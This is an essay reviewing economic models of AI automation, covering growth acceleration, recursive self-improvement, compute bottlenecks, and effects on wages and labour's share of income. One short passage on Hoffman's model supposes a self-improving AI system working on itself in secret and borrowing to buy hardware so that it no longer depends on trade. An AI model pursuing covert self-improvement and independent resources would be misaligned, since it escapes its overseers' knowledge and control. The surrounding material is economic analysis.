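Without computers, a shortage of thought stops growth. With them, every addition to capital brings some thought with it.

The term χK enters the formula twice, once as part of K and once as the hardware for digital thought. In Hanson's model and in the one-stock model with equipment and robots, owners have to split their machines between two uses, so a unit that works as a tool cannot also be a worker. Growiec and colleagues let the same computer do both at once. In the last row of the table this adds only 1% to output, because computers are a small part of capital. The gain would be much larger if owners could choose the share of computers freely and people had become negligible. If owners had to split the stock,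 they would put half into each use and produce half a unit of output per unit of capital. With double use they would turn all capital into computers and produce a whole unit (own calculation).

Whether double use makes sense depends on the machine. A warehouse robot lifts boxes and also decides which box to lift. A processor in a data centre only supplies instructions, so treating it as a substitute for an excavator seems hard to defend. The formula works best if most of the computers it covers are robots.

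Growiec and colleagues also assume that new knowledge improves only software. They count a faster processor as more capital, not as better technology. Since hardware and software are complements, even unlimited software can raise output only to a fixed multiple of hardware, which is 2 in the example. Once machines do all the thinking, output grows about as fast as hardware, and new knowledge no longer speeds it up. In the linear models, by contrast, steady technical progress makes growth accelerate without end. The defence of this assumption is that thermodynamics sets a minimum on the energy that computation uses. But that minimum may be far off. Growiec and colleagues cite evidence that the energy a computer needs for a given calculation has halved every year and a half for 60 years.

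In the American data for 1968 to 2019, machines made up a rising share of hardware, programs made up a rising share of software, and software as a whole grew faster than hardware. The accumulation of human capital contributed most to economic growth, followed by that of digital software.

Growiec and colleagues go on to predict full automation and growth about ten times as fast. Their historical estimates support this forecast less than they seem to, because they come from a version of the model in which some tasks always need people, so that human thought and digital software are complements. The forecast assumes that the two are substitutes. The change is reasonable, since programs could do few whole jobs before 2019, but it means that the data do not test the assumption that produces fast growth.

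Their distinction is more persuasive as a warning about historical comparisons. When machines took over physical labour in the Industrial Revolution, people moved into work that required thought. That experience is weak evidence of where people would go if machines took over thought as well.

### Software that improves itself

In the same framework, research also needs hardware and software, so computers can contribute to the knowledge that makes them more useful. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of machine learning, published a simple model of such a loop in 1985. In it, a fixed yearly budget buys machine researchers, and researchers of both kinds make the next machines cheaper. Write R for the number of researchers, human and machine, and x for the number of machine researchers that one dollar buys:

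R' = yearly budget × x

growth rate of x = k × R

The constant k measures how much each researcher speeds up progress. While R hardly changes, x grows exponentially, as under Moore's law. Once machines add noticeably to R, the growth rate of x also rises, and the solution becomes infinite at a finite date, which Solomonoff called the infinity point.

Suppose the human researchers halve the cost of a machine every two years, and the budget at first buys machines equal to 1% of their number each year. The research community then doubles in a little over nine years and becomes infinite about three years later (own calculation). This assumes that each researcher contributes the same percentage improvement however advanced the machines already are. If ideas get harder to find quickly enough, the community never becomes infinite.

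Solomonoff's budget comes from outside the model. Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, considers an AI system that has to earn the money for its own hardware. Its intelligence is

I = S^α × H^β

S is its software and H, in this model only, is its hardware. The system spends a share e of its effort on improving its software and the rest on earning money:

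S' = b × e × I

H' = c × (1 − e) × I

b and c are constants that convert effort into software and hardware. To grow as fast as possible, the system should set e at α/(α + β). If the exponents are equal, it spends half its effort on each.

At the best split, software and hardware grow in proportion. Doubling both multiplies intelligence by 2^(α+β), which determines how long the next doubling takes. If α + β = 1, intelligence also doubles. The system then adds twice as much each year to stocks that are twice as large, so the percentage growth rate stays the same.

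If the exponents add up to 0.8, doubling both stocks multiplies intelligence by 1.74, and each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before. Growth continues, but its percentage rate keeps falling. If the exponents add up to 1.2, doubling both stocks multiplies intelligence by 2.3, and each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. If the first doubling then takes two years, infinitely many doublings fit into about 15 years, which is a singularity (own calculation).

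Hoffman asked whether a self-improving system would get far ahead of its rivals by working on itself in secret. A system that spends half its effort earning money relies on trade, so its progress still depends on the rest of the economy. It could change this by borrowing money for hardware and putting its own effort into software.

He also shows that the best split stays the same if hardware gets cheaper at a steady rate. The growth path does change, however. Let h be the rate at which the price falls. If α + β is below 1, growth no longer slows towards zero but settles at

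growth rate of I = β × h / (1 − α − β)

With both exponents at 0.4 and a price that halves every two years, growth is 69% a year (own calculation). As in Hanson's formula, a price trend from outside the model sustains growth despite diminishing returns.

### Experiments and researchers in AI laboratories

Hoffman's system improves its software purely by thinking. AI laboratories also have to test their ideas, usually by training models, which takes a great deal of hardware. Hardware therefore enters AI research both as capital, when it runs experiments, and as labour, when it runs automated researchers, but a chip cannot do both at once.

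Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask what happens if a laboratory automates its researchers but gets no more hardware. With H again standing for people, here human researchers, their model is

S' = θ × S^φ × F(E, H + U)^λ

E is the hardware for experiments and θ is a constant. The exponent φ measures how existing software affects the search for more, and it is below 1 if improvements get harder to find. λ is 1 or less because people who work in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. U, the number of automated researchers, is the effective compute available to run them divided by the amount each one needs. Better software therefore allows more automated researchers to run, and they improve the software further.

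F is a constant-elasticity function. Whether software improves explosively depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between experiments and researchers:

| σ | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ) × λ > 1 |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

γ is the weight on experiments. As in production, the scarce input, here the hardware for experiments, puts a ceiling on research effort if σ is below 1. An explosion then requires φ above 1, in which case human researchers could cause one unaided, and Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible. With φ = 0.5, λ = 0.7 and γ = 0.5, there is an explosion only if σ is above 1 (own calculation).

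They estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The data cover the years each company existed between 2014 and 2024, except that OpenAI's start in 2016 and Anthropic's in 2022. They report 27 yearly observations, though the years they list add up to 25. They then compared research hardware per employee with the ratio of wages to hardware rental prices, as in the usual estimates for capital and labour.

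This gave a σ of 2.58. But researchers may learn little about a large model from an experiment that was informative for a small one, so Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that researchers and experiments are perfect complements, like left and right shoes.

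The results differ because the two versions use different prices for an experiment. One uses the price of a unit of computation, which fell sharply relative to wages. Laboratories used far more computation per employee, which looks like substitution of computation for labour. The other uses the price of an experiment at the scale of the best models, which rose relative to wages because those models grew so quickly. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which is consistent with experiments being essential to their research.

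In a laboratory where experiments and researchers have equal weights, multiplying the number of researchers by 1,000 raises research effort about 330-fold if σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, is 2.58, and not at all if σ is zero (own calculation).

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had data on how much hardware each laboratory used for training but not for research, so they assumed that research always used a third as much, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the version with large experiments, this assumption means that a laboratory can run the same number of experiments every year, as they acknowledge. It also puts the same training figures on both sides of the equation, so the very close fit to the data means little.

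The ratio of experimental to training computing is in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, which would make the ratio nine to one instead of one to three. A constant error in the ratio would not affect either estimate of σ, but a ratio that changed over the years would.

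Whitfill and Wu also note that their employee counts include people who do no research, that many of their wage figures come from job advertisements and similar sources, and that four companies are a small sample. They add that if the simple version were right, including the size of training runs in the equation should not have changed σ. The change counts against the estimate of 2.58, but it does not establish that σ is near zero.

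Even if σ is low, automated researchers could get around the bottleneck if they extrapolated better than people from small experiments to large ones, because the same hardware would then support more useful experiments. The model includes a factor for this ability but holds it constant. How much better than people automated researchers could get is unknown.

### How strong the feedback is now

Whitfill and Wu are also among the co-authors of Cunningham and colleagues, who call the findings on σ inconclusive. They avoid choosing a value by asking how much better AI raises research effort in total, whatever the mix of inputs. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that speeds up even if the number of people and the amount of hardware stay constant. It happens if

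return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of software efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both tripled every year, which makes the return 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Tripling software efficiency raises the score by about 7 points, and doubling efficiency raises it by about 4.5 (own calculation).

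These figures imply that each extra point must raise research effort by about 15% for software efficiency to keep doubling at a steady pace. Each doubling brings 4.5 points, which double research effort, and the next doubling needs twice the effort to take the same time. If each point raises effort by more than this, each doubling takes less time than the last.

To compare this threshold with experience, they use a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when AI still had no clear effect on productivity. The reported gain works out at about 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold. To meet the threshold over the whole period, staff would have had to become about 12 times as productive (own calculation).

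Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. The gain also applies to people's work, which is only part of research. If people account for a third of research effort and the inputs combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, making people four times as productive raises total effort by only 59%, or 3% per point (own calculation).

Other uncertainties point the opposite way. Productivity gains probably came late in the period, as AI systems became able to do more of the work. If all of the fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those added 17%, which is above the threshold (own calculation). The threshold also depends on how fast software has been improving. Keeping their other assumptions, it would be as follows (own calculation):

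| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Research effort that each point must add |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

All of these growth rates appear among the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect. With the highest, a 9% gain would already be enough.

They also describe a way to estimate the gain from spending. Under their assumptions, a model scoring one point higher is worth as much to research as running 15% to 30% more copies of the old one. Multiplying that percentage by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers gives the effect on total research effort. At 30%, that share would have to be about half to reach the threshold, and at 15%, even spending everything on running AI researchers would fall slightly short (own calculation).

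Laboratories do not publish this share, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low. It is rising quickly, though. A chart that Willison (2026) describes on his blog shows that the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. At that rate, a year of 250 working days would cost $150,000 (own calculation).

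Two of the co-authors, in a note for the research organisation METR (2026), called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Watching the speed of AI progress would not settle the question either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the same two opposing effects, feedback and the growing difficulty of research, and points out that feedback can pass the threshold before any acceleration is visible. Progress can also be fast while feedback is below the threshold, for instance because companies keep buying more hardware.

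### When feedback runs through the rest of the economy

So far the hardware has stayed fixed, but in practice better AI earns money to buy more chips and can also help design them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study these loops together in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*. In their model, growth becomes explosive if the feedback between research sectors and the feedback from higher output together overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

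Two sectors show how this can happen even if neither could sustain acceleration alone. Let software research and chip research follow

S' = S^0.8 × Q^0.3

Q' = Q^0.8 × S^0.3

where Q is the quality of chips. With Q fixed, growth in S slows down, because 0.8 is below 1. But if S and Q rise together, each grows as if its exponent were 1.1, and both accelerate. In general, two sectors like these accelerate if the product of their effects on each other is greater than the product of their own shortfalls from 1. Here 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 exceeds 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 (own calculation). A weak link between sectors can therefore be enough when each is already close to the threshold.

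This helps explain why, in their simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, growth becomes infinite within six years when they fully automate software research but only 5% of the other sectors. They find that the result holds despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough.

In an earlier essay that drew on work by two of the same economists, the research group Forethought gave rough odds for each loop. It put the chance that software research alone would sustain acceleration at about 50%, compared with 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These odds are judgements, but their order is plausible because producing more chips of an existing design, as in the linear models, does not require ideas that get harder to find.

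The simulation by Davidson and colleagues and the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, which share an author, Halperin, seem to conflict because they describe different situations. Davidson and colleagues assume that AI already does all software research. Cunningham and colleagues use data from laboratories where people still do much of it, and they leave out the economic loops, partly because these are slower. One can consistently believe that feedback is too weak to make growth explode at present but would be strong enough under full automation.

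Evidence about the present is also weak evidence about full automation. While research still needs people, their limited time restricts what better AI can add, which keeps the measured gain from each point low. The gain could jump when the last human task is automated, for the same reason that output in the task models takes off only then. But the simulation cannot show that this will happen soon, because the pace of automation is one of its assumptions.

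Cunningham and colleagues describe two further ways acceleration could stall. First, AI may speed up only some parts of software. If two processes each use half of a laboratory's computing and AI eliminates one's need for computing, efficiency doubles but then stops improving until the other process improves. Second, AI may improve mainly at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as optimising code, while the abilities that most jobs require improve slowly. Software research could then accelerate with little effect on the wider economy. Trammell and Korinek reach a related conclusion from growth theory, that automating production would transform growth but automating research might not do so by itself.

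## Wages and the division of income

An economy can grow much faster while people's wages fall. In Hanson's simplest model, wages rise for as long as growth is slow and begin to fall when it speeds up. Until machine workers appear, people earn in proportion to output per head, which rises by 2.8% a year in his example. Afterwards employers can choose between a person and a unit of hardware, so the two must earn the same:

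wage = (I − g_P) × P

The right-hand side is what a unit of hardware has to earn. If the interest rate, I, is constant, the wage falls as fast as the hardware price, halving every two years. Four years of this decline cancel the fourfold rise in the wage from fifty years of growth at 2.8%. But the interest rate rises from about 6% to 47% during the transition, which doubles what hardware has to earn and delays the fall in the wage by two years (own calculation).

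In the model, the wage falls because hardware gets cheaper. If the hardware price and the interest rate stayed constant, the wage would stop rising but would not fall. The model sets no minimum wage, and Hanson notes that the wage could drop below human subsistence if machines can be sustained on less.

If some jobs stay human-only and keep an exponent of 0.05, wages eventually rise with output per head, by almost 30% a year. Wages would still fall for the first few years, as people who had lost other jobs crowded into the human-only ones (own calculation).

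### How far ahead people stay in the last jobs

In Hanson's continuum of jobs, a person earns a(b) times as much as a unit of hardware, where a(b) is the human advantage in the job at the border between machine and human work:

wage = a(b) × (I − g_P) × P

As machines take over more jobs, a(b) rises and P falls. While people still do most jobs, wages rise as long as output grows faster than the population. Wages can keep rising if a(b) has no upper bound and grows quickly enough. If a(b) is bounded, its growth must eventually stop, and wages then fall with the hardware price as before.

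How quickly depends on how fast the economy grows. With Hanson's long-run growth of 45% a year, the results are as follows (own calculation):

| Human advantage in the border job each time the share of human jobs halves | Long-run change in wages per year |
|---|---|
| Stays the same (upper bound reached) | −35% |
| Rises by 41% | −9% |
| Doubles | +4% |
| Quadruples | +17% |

Wages rise if each halving raises the human advantage by more than about 74%. In all four rows labour's share of income goes to zero, because people do an ever smaller share of the jobs.

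### Automation against capital accumulation

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, derive a similar dividing line from the complexity of tasks. They prefer to measure complexity by the computation a machine needs to perform the task. In their model, machines can do every task below a complexity limit that rises exponentially. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, machines reach it at a definite date and wages collapse, however much people save. Their argument for a maximum is that the human brain can do only a finite amount of computation. The same argument would put an upper bound on Hanson's a(b), except in jobs where customers want a person.

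Wages can also collapse before machines can do everything. In their model the tasks are gross complements, and in any task that machines can do, one unit of capital does as much as one person. In one of their examples there are ten units of capital per person and σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.2. The table gives values calculated from their formula (own calculation):

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per person | Wage | Labour's share of income |
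|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 100% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

At first, automation lets people concentrate on fewer tasks while plentiful capital does the rest, and nearly all the gain goes to wages. Near the end of automation, so few tasks need people that labour is no longer scarce. People then return to tasks that machines can also do, and their wage equals the cost of using a machine for the same work.

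More capital would make labour scarce again, so the outcome depends on whether capital grows faster than the human tasks disappear. Korinek and Suh work this out for tasks without a maximum complexity, where machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. With the values they use in their simulations, capital can grow by at most 18% a year in the long run, and wages behave as follows (own calculation):

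| Remaining human tasks taken over per year | Long-run wage growth | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 57% |
| 5% | 10% | 29% |
| 12% | 12% | Falls to zero |
| More than 18% | None, after a collapse | Falls to zero |

(Their paper has labour's share rising to one in the third case. That must be a mistake, because output there grows by 18% a year and wages by only 12%.)

Faster automation helps wages up to a point and hurts them beyond it. If people save 56% of output, wages collapse when machines take over more than 18% of the remaining tasks each year. If people saved 30%, capital could grow by only 5% a year, and the limit on automation would fall to 5% (own calculation). Jones and Tonetti, relying on ChatGPT's judgement, estimate that the rate of automation in American private business since 1950 was 1.7%.

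Korinek and Suh also simulate full automation within 20 years and within five. In the 20-year case, wages rise slightly and then collapse before machines can do everything. In the five-year case, they collapse after about three years. In another simulation, AI automates many tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages again collapse, but recover from about the ninth year, once enough capital has accumulated. Korinek's summary, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), stresses that wages may decline even if full automation never happens.

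The size of the wage collapse is much less certain than its cause. In the simulations, the wage after full automation is 36% of its starting level (own calculation). Trammell and Korinek point out that economists can't separately observe how productive people are and how much weight their tasks have in output. Different combinations of the two fit the same data but give different wages once machines can do everything. With σ at 0.5, as in the simulations, another combination that fits equally well would make the final wage four times as high, or 43% above the starting level (own calculation).

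### Wages can rise while labour's share falls

A wage is labour's share of income multiplied by output per worker, so it can rise while the share goes to zero. Take the earlier economy with one unit of labour whose hardware grows 1,000-fold (own calculation):

| σ between hardware and labour | Wage, relative to the start | Labour's share, from 50% at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 99.9% |
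| 1 | 32 times | 50% |
| 2 | 16 times | 3% |
| Infinite | Unchanged | 0.1% |

With σ at 2, people receive almost none of the economy's income but earn 16 times as much as before. Trammell and Korinek show more generally that if production has constant returns to scale and uses only capital and labour, more or better capital never lowers wages, and it raises wages if capital has diminishing returns.

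Humanoid robots have been compared to immigrants. If immigrants have the same skills as everyone else, wages return to their old level once the economy has built enough capital for the larger workforce. If their skills differ, the existing population as a whole gains from trading with them, although people whose skills are most like the immigrants' may lose.

But in the small economy at the start, robots permanently lowered the wage from 1.33 to 0.53. If 1,000 immigrants had joined its 1,000 people and 8,000 machines instead, the wage would have dipped to 1.06 and recovered once there were 16,000 machines (own calculation). Unlike immigrants, robots have to be built, so they compete with ordinary equipment for investment. Owners who can buy robots no longer find it worthwhile to give each worker eight machines.

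Trammell and Korinek call technology with this effect "labor-depleting". Their example is the economy with two sectors, one run by robots alone and one where people use machines. When a machine in the robot sector produces 0.1 units a year, owners keep about six machines per person in the human sector, and each person earns 1.22. If robot-sector machines become four times as productive, owners move machines there until each person has only 0.76, and the wage halves to 0.61 (own calculation). The wage would rise only if the human sector's technology improved at least half as fast as the robots.

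In the model that splits one stock of capital between equipment and robots, wages similarly fall if general technology improves less than β times as fast as robots get cheaper, where β is the exponent on equipment. If β is one-third and robots get cheaper as fast as Hanson's hardware, general technology would have to improve by about 12% a year to keep wages from falling (own calculation).

Land and other fixed factors make wages less likely to rise, because people and machines then share a resource that nobody can make more of. If only machines improve and land receives a constant share λ of income, Trammell and Korinek's condition for rising wages simplifies to σ < 1/λ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. With a land share of 5%, wages rise if σ is below 20, and with the 23% that Hanson's exponents leave unassigned, they rise if it is below 4.3 (own calculation).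 Wages fall if machines and people are perfect substitutes.

Korinek and Suh get a harsher result because they hold technology constant apart from automation. If one factor of production is also fixed, capital stops growing, so automation always overtakes it eventually. In a simulation where the fixed factor receives 10% of income and machines take over tasks at the slow historical pace, wages peak after about ten years.

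### The value of the compute a person saves

Restrepo expects wages to settle at a positive level. Once compute works in every bottleneck task, a person's work is worth the compute needed to replace it:

wage = A × a(j)

A is the output from one more unit of compute, and j is the task in which the person saves the most compute. People in supplementary work that has not been automated earn less than the cost of the compute needed to replace them, since otherwise the work would be automated. In the earlier example with ten people and two tasks that machines can do, raising the amount of hardware from 4,000 to 64,000 units leaves each person's wage at 5 but reduces labour's share of income from 20% to 1.5% (own calculation).

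In Hanson's model, the wage also equals the value of the hardware that would replace a person. The wage keeps falling because the stock of hardware grows by 80% a year while output grows by only 45%, so each unit of hardware adds less and less to output. In Restrepo's model, output and compute grow at the same rate, and each unit of compute always adds the same amount to output, A. The model leaves out land, buildings and other equipment, which could become scarce as compute multiplies. I think this omission is the weakest point of the result, since real data centres need all of them.

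The same gap affects Restrepo's claim that workers as a group earn more than before artificial general intelligence (AGI). He imagines some of them setting up a zone without AGI and producing as they used to. They would earn their old wages there, so the rest of the economy must pay at least as much. Restrepo accepts that this argument fails if the zone needs other scarce inputs, because it would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. He also compares wages with those in an economy that has no compute at all, unlike today's.

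How wages reach their final level depends on what limits automation. If the limit is the amount of compute, machines take over each task only when they become cheap enough, and total wages rise smoothly. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, people who do the last tasks can earn a large premium, which disappears as soon as someone works out how to automate them. Many people would then lose income suddenly, even though the final wage is the same in both cases.

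The final wage in dollars is very uncertain because it depends on how much computation the human brain performs. Restrepo gives estimates of 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second. At the October 2026 rent for an H100, that much computation costs about $34 and $3,400 an hour, respectively (own calculation).

### How much compute before the limit matters

Restrepo's formula also gives a limit on labour's share of income:

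labour's share ≤ human compute / (machine compute + human compute)

Human compute is the number of people multiplied by the compute needed to replace each of them. At 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second per person, eight billion people have a total of 8 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^27 operations per second. Restrepo puts the capacity of all computers at about 10^21, based on an estimate from 2023. People would then have 80,000 to 8 million times as much compute as machines, and the limit on labour's share would be above 99.99% (own calculation), which is too high to constrain that share at present.

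Newer data raise the machine total considerably. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the worldwide stock at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. Epoch AI published the data in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. At about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second per H100, the total is 3 × 10^22 operations per second (own calculation). The estimate covers dedicated AI chips from five designers, not phones or ordinary computers. Trammell and Korinek give a figure for Nvidia's chips alone that implies about 10^22, so the order of magnitude seems sound. The comparison with 10^21 is less exact because the two estimates may count operations of different precision.

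According to Epoch AI, the stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. The table shows how much it would have to grow from 3 × 10^22, and how long that would take if it kept tripling every year (own calculation):

| Limit on labour's share | Growth needed if a person equals 10^16 | Years | Growth needed if a person equals 10^18 | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds, roughly today's share | 1,300-fold | 7 | 130,000-fold | 11 |
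| 10% | 24,000-fold | 9 | 2.4 million-fold | 13 |
| 1% | 260,000-fold | 11 | 26 million-fold | 16 |

Tripling for that long would be very hard. The 15 million H100 equivalents draw over 10 gigawatts, so even the smallest increase in the table would require 13,000 gigawatts if chips did not become more efficient (own calculation). If the stock doubled every two years, that increase would take 21 years instead of seven.

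The formula behind these dates applies only after machines can do all bottleneck work, and it assumes software about as efficient as the brain, so the dates are not forecasts of labour's share. That share could fall much earlier if automation outpaces capital accumulation, as in Korinek and Suh's model. If some bottleneck tasks always need people, the limit never applies.

### Income from what people own

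Falling wages need not make people poorer if they own capital. In Hanson's model, income per person can rise rapidly while wages collapse, as long as people keep a constant fraction of all capital.

Someone who earns $60,000 a year and owns $100,000 of ordinary capital when the first machine workers appear would have a wage of about $3,750 ten years later. At 47% interest, the capital earns $47,000 a year instead of $6,000. The owner could spend all of it and still have $100,000, but would own a rapidly shrinking share of the economy. To keep that share constant, the owner would have to reinvest all but $2,000 in the first year. The amount left to spend would then grow by 45% a year and reach about $180,000 after another ten years (own calculation). Someone who starts with no capital has only the falling wage and can save nothing once it drops below subsistence.

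In this model, people do equally well whether they own hardware or other capital, such as buildings or railway shares, because the higher earnings of hardware only make up for its loss of value. Hardware owners could do better for a time if chips were in short supply, as they were in 2026.

Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These shares show who controls compute more than who receives the income from it, because the companies have many shareholders and lenders. The amounts of money involved are also still small compared with those in an economy where compute would receive nearly all income. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, American investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking was 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, and this figure measures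 spending on new capacity rather than earnings from existing capacity.

Who owns capital can also affect how much of it there is. *Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2015) describes an economy where the young save part of their earnings for old age and programmers write code that works together with machines. When code starts to last longer, programmers at first become more valuable, because their code will earn money for longer. Wages and saving rise. But old code accumulates and competes with new code. If 70% of code survives each generation instead of none, the same number of programmers eventually maintain 3.3 times as much of it (own calculation). Demand for programmers then falls, the young save less, and the economy may end up with so little capital that everyone is worse off than before code became longer-lasting.

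This outcome is less likely if the young save a lot or if code can easily replace machines, and it depends on parents not saving for their children. Benzell and colleagues find that well-designed redistribution can prevent it, while limits on intellectual property or labour supply may make it worse. Restrepo mentions a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and distributing the income from it.

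### What machine workers consume

Hanson also counts the machines as part of the population. In his example, machine workers multiply much faster than output grows, so output per worker, human or machine, falls by 35% a year. Over ten years, output grows 90-fold and the number of machine workers almost 2,900-fold, so output per machine worker falls to about a thirtieth of its initial level (own calculation). Hanson calls this Malthusian, after the idea that a population grows until its members earn only what it costs to support them. He concludes that consumption per intelligence falls rapidly.

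His equations don't determine how much of that consumption goes to machines. Even an independent machine that borrowed the money for its hardware earns exactly enough to cover interest and depreciation, and has nothing left to spend (own calculation). People could therefore receive all the consumption, and consumption per person could rise while average consumption across people and machines fell.

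A machine could consume more if it owned other capital, or if its creators gave it debt-free hardware. The average would matter most if machine workers had interests of their own. Hanson's definition allows for this because it includes uploads, which are computer simulations of particular human brains.
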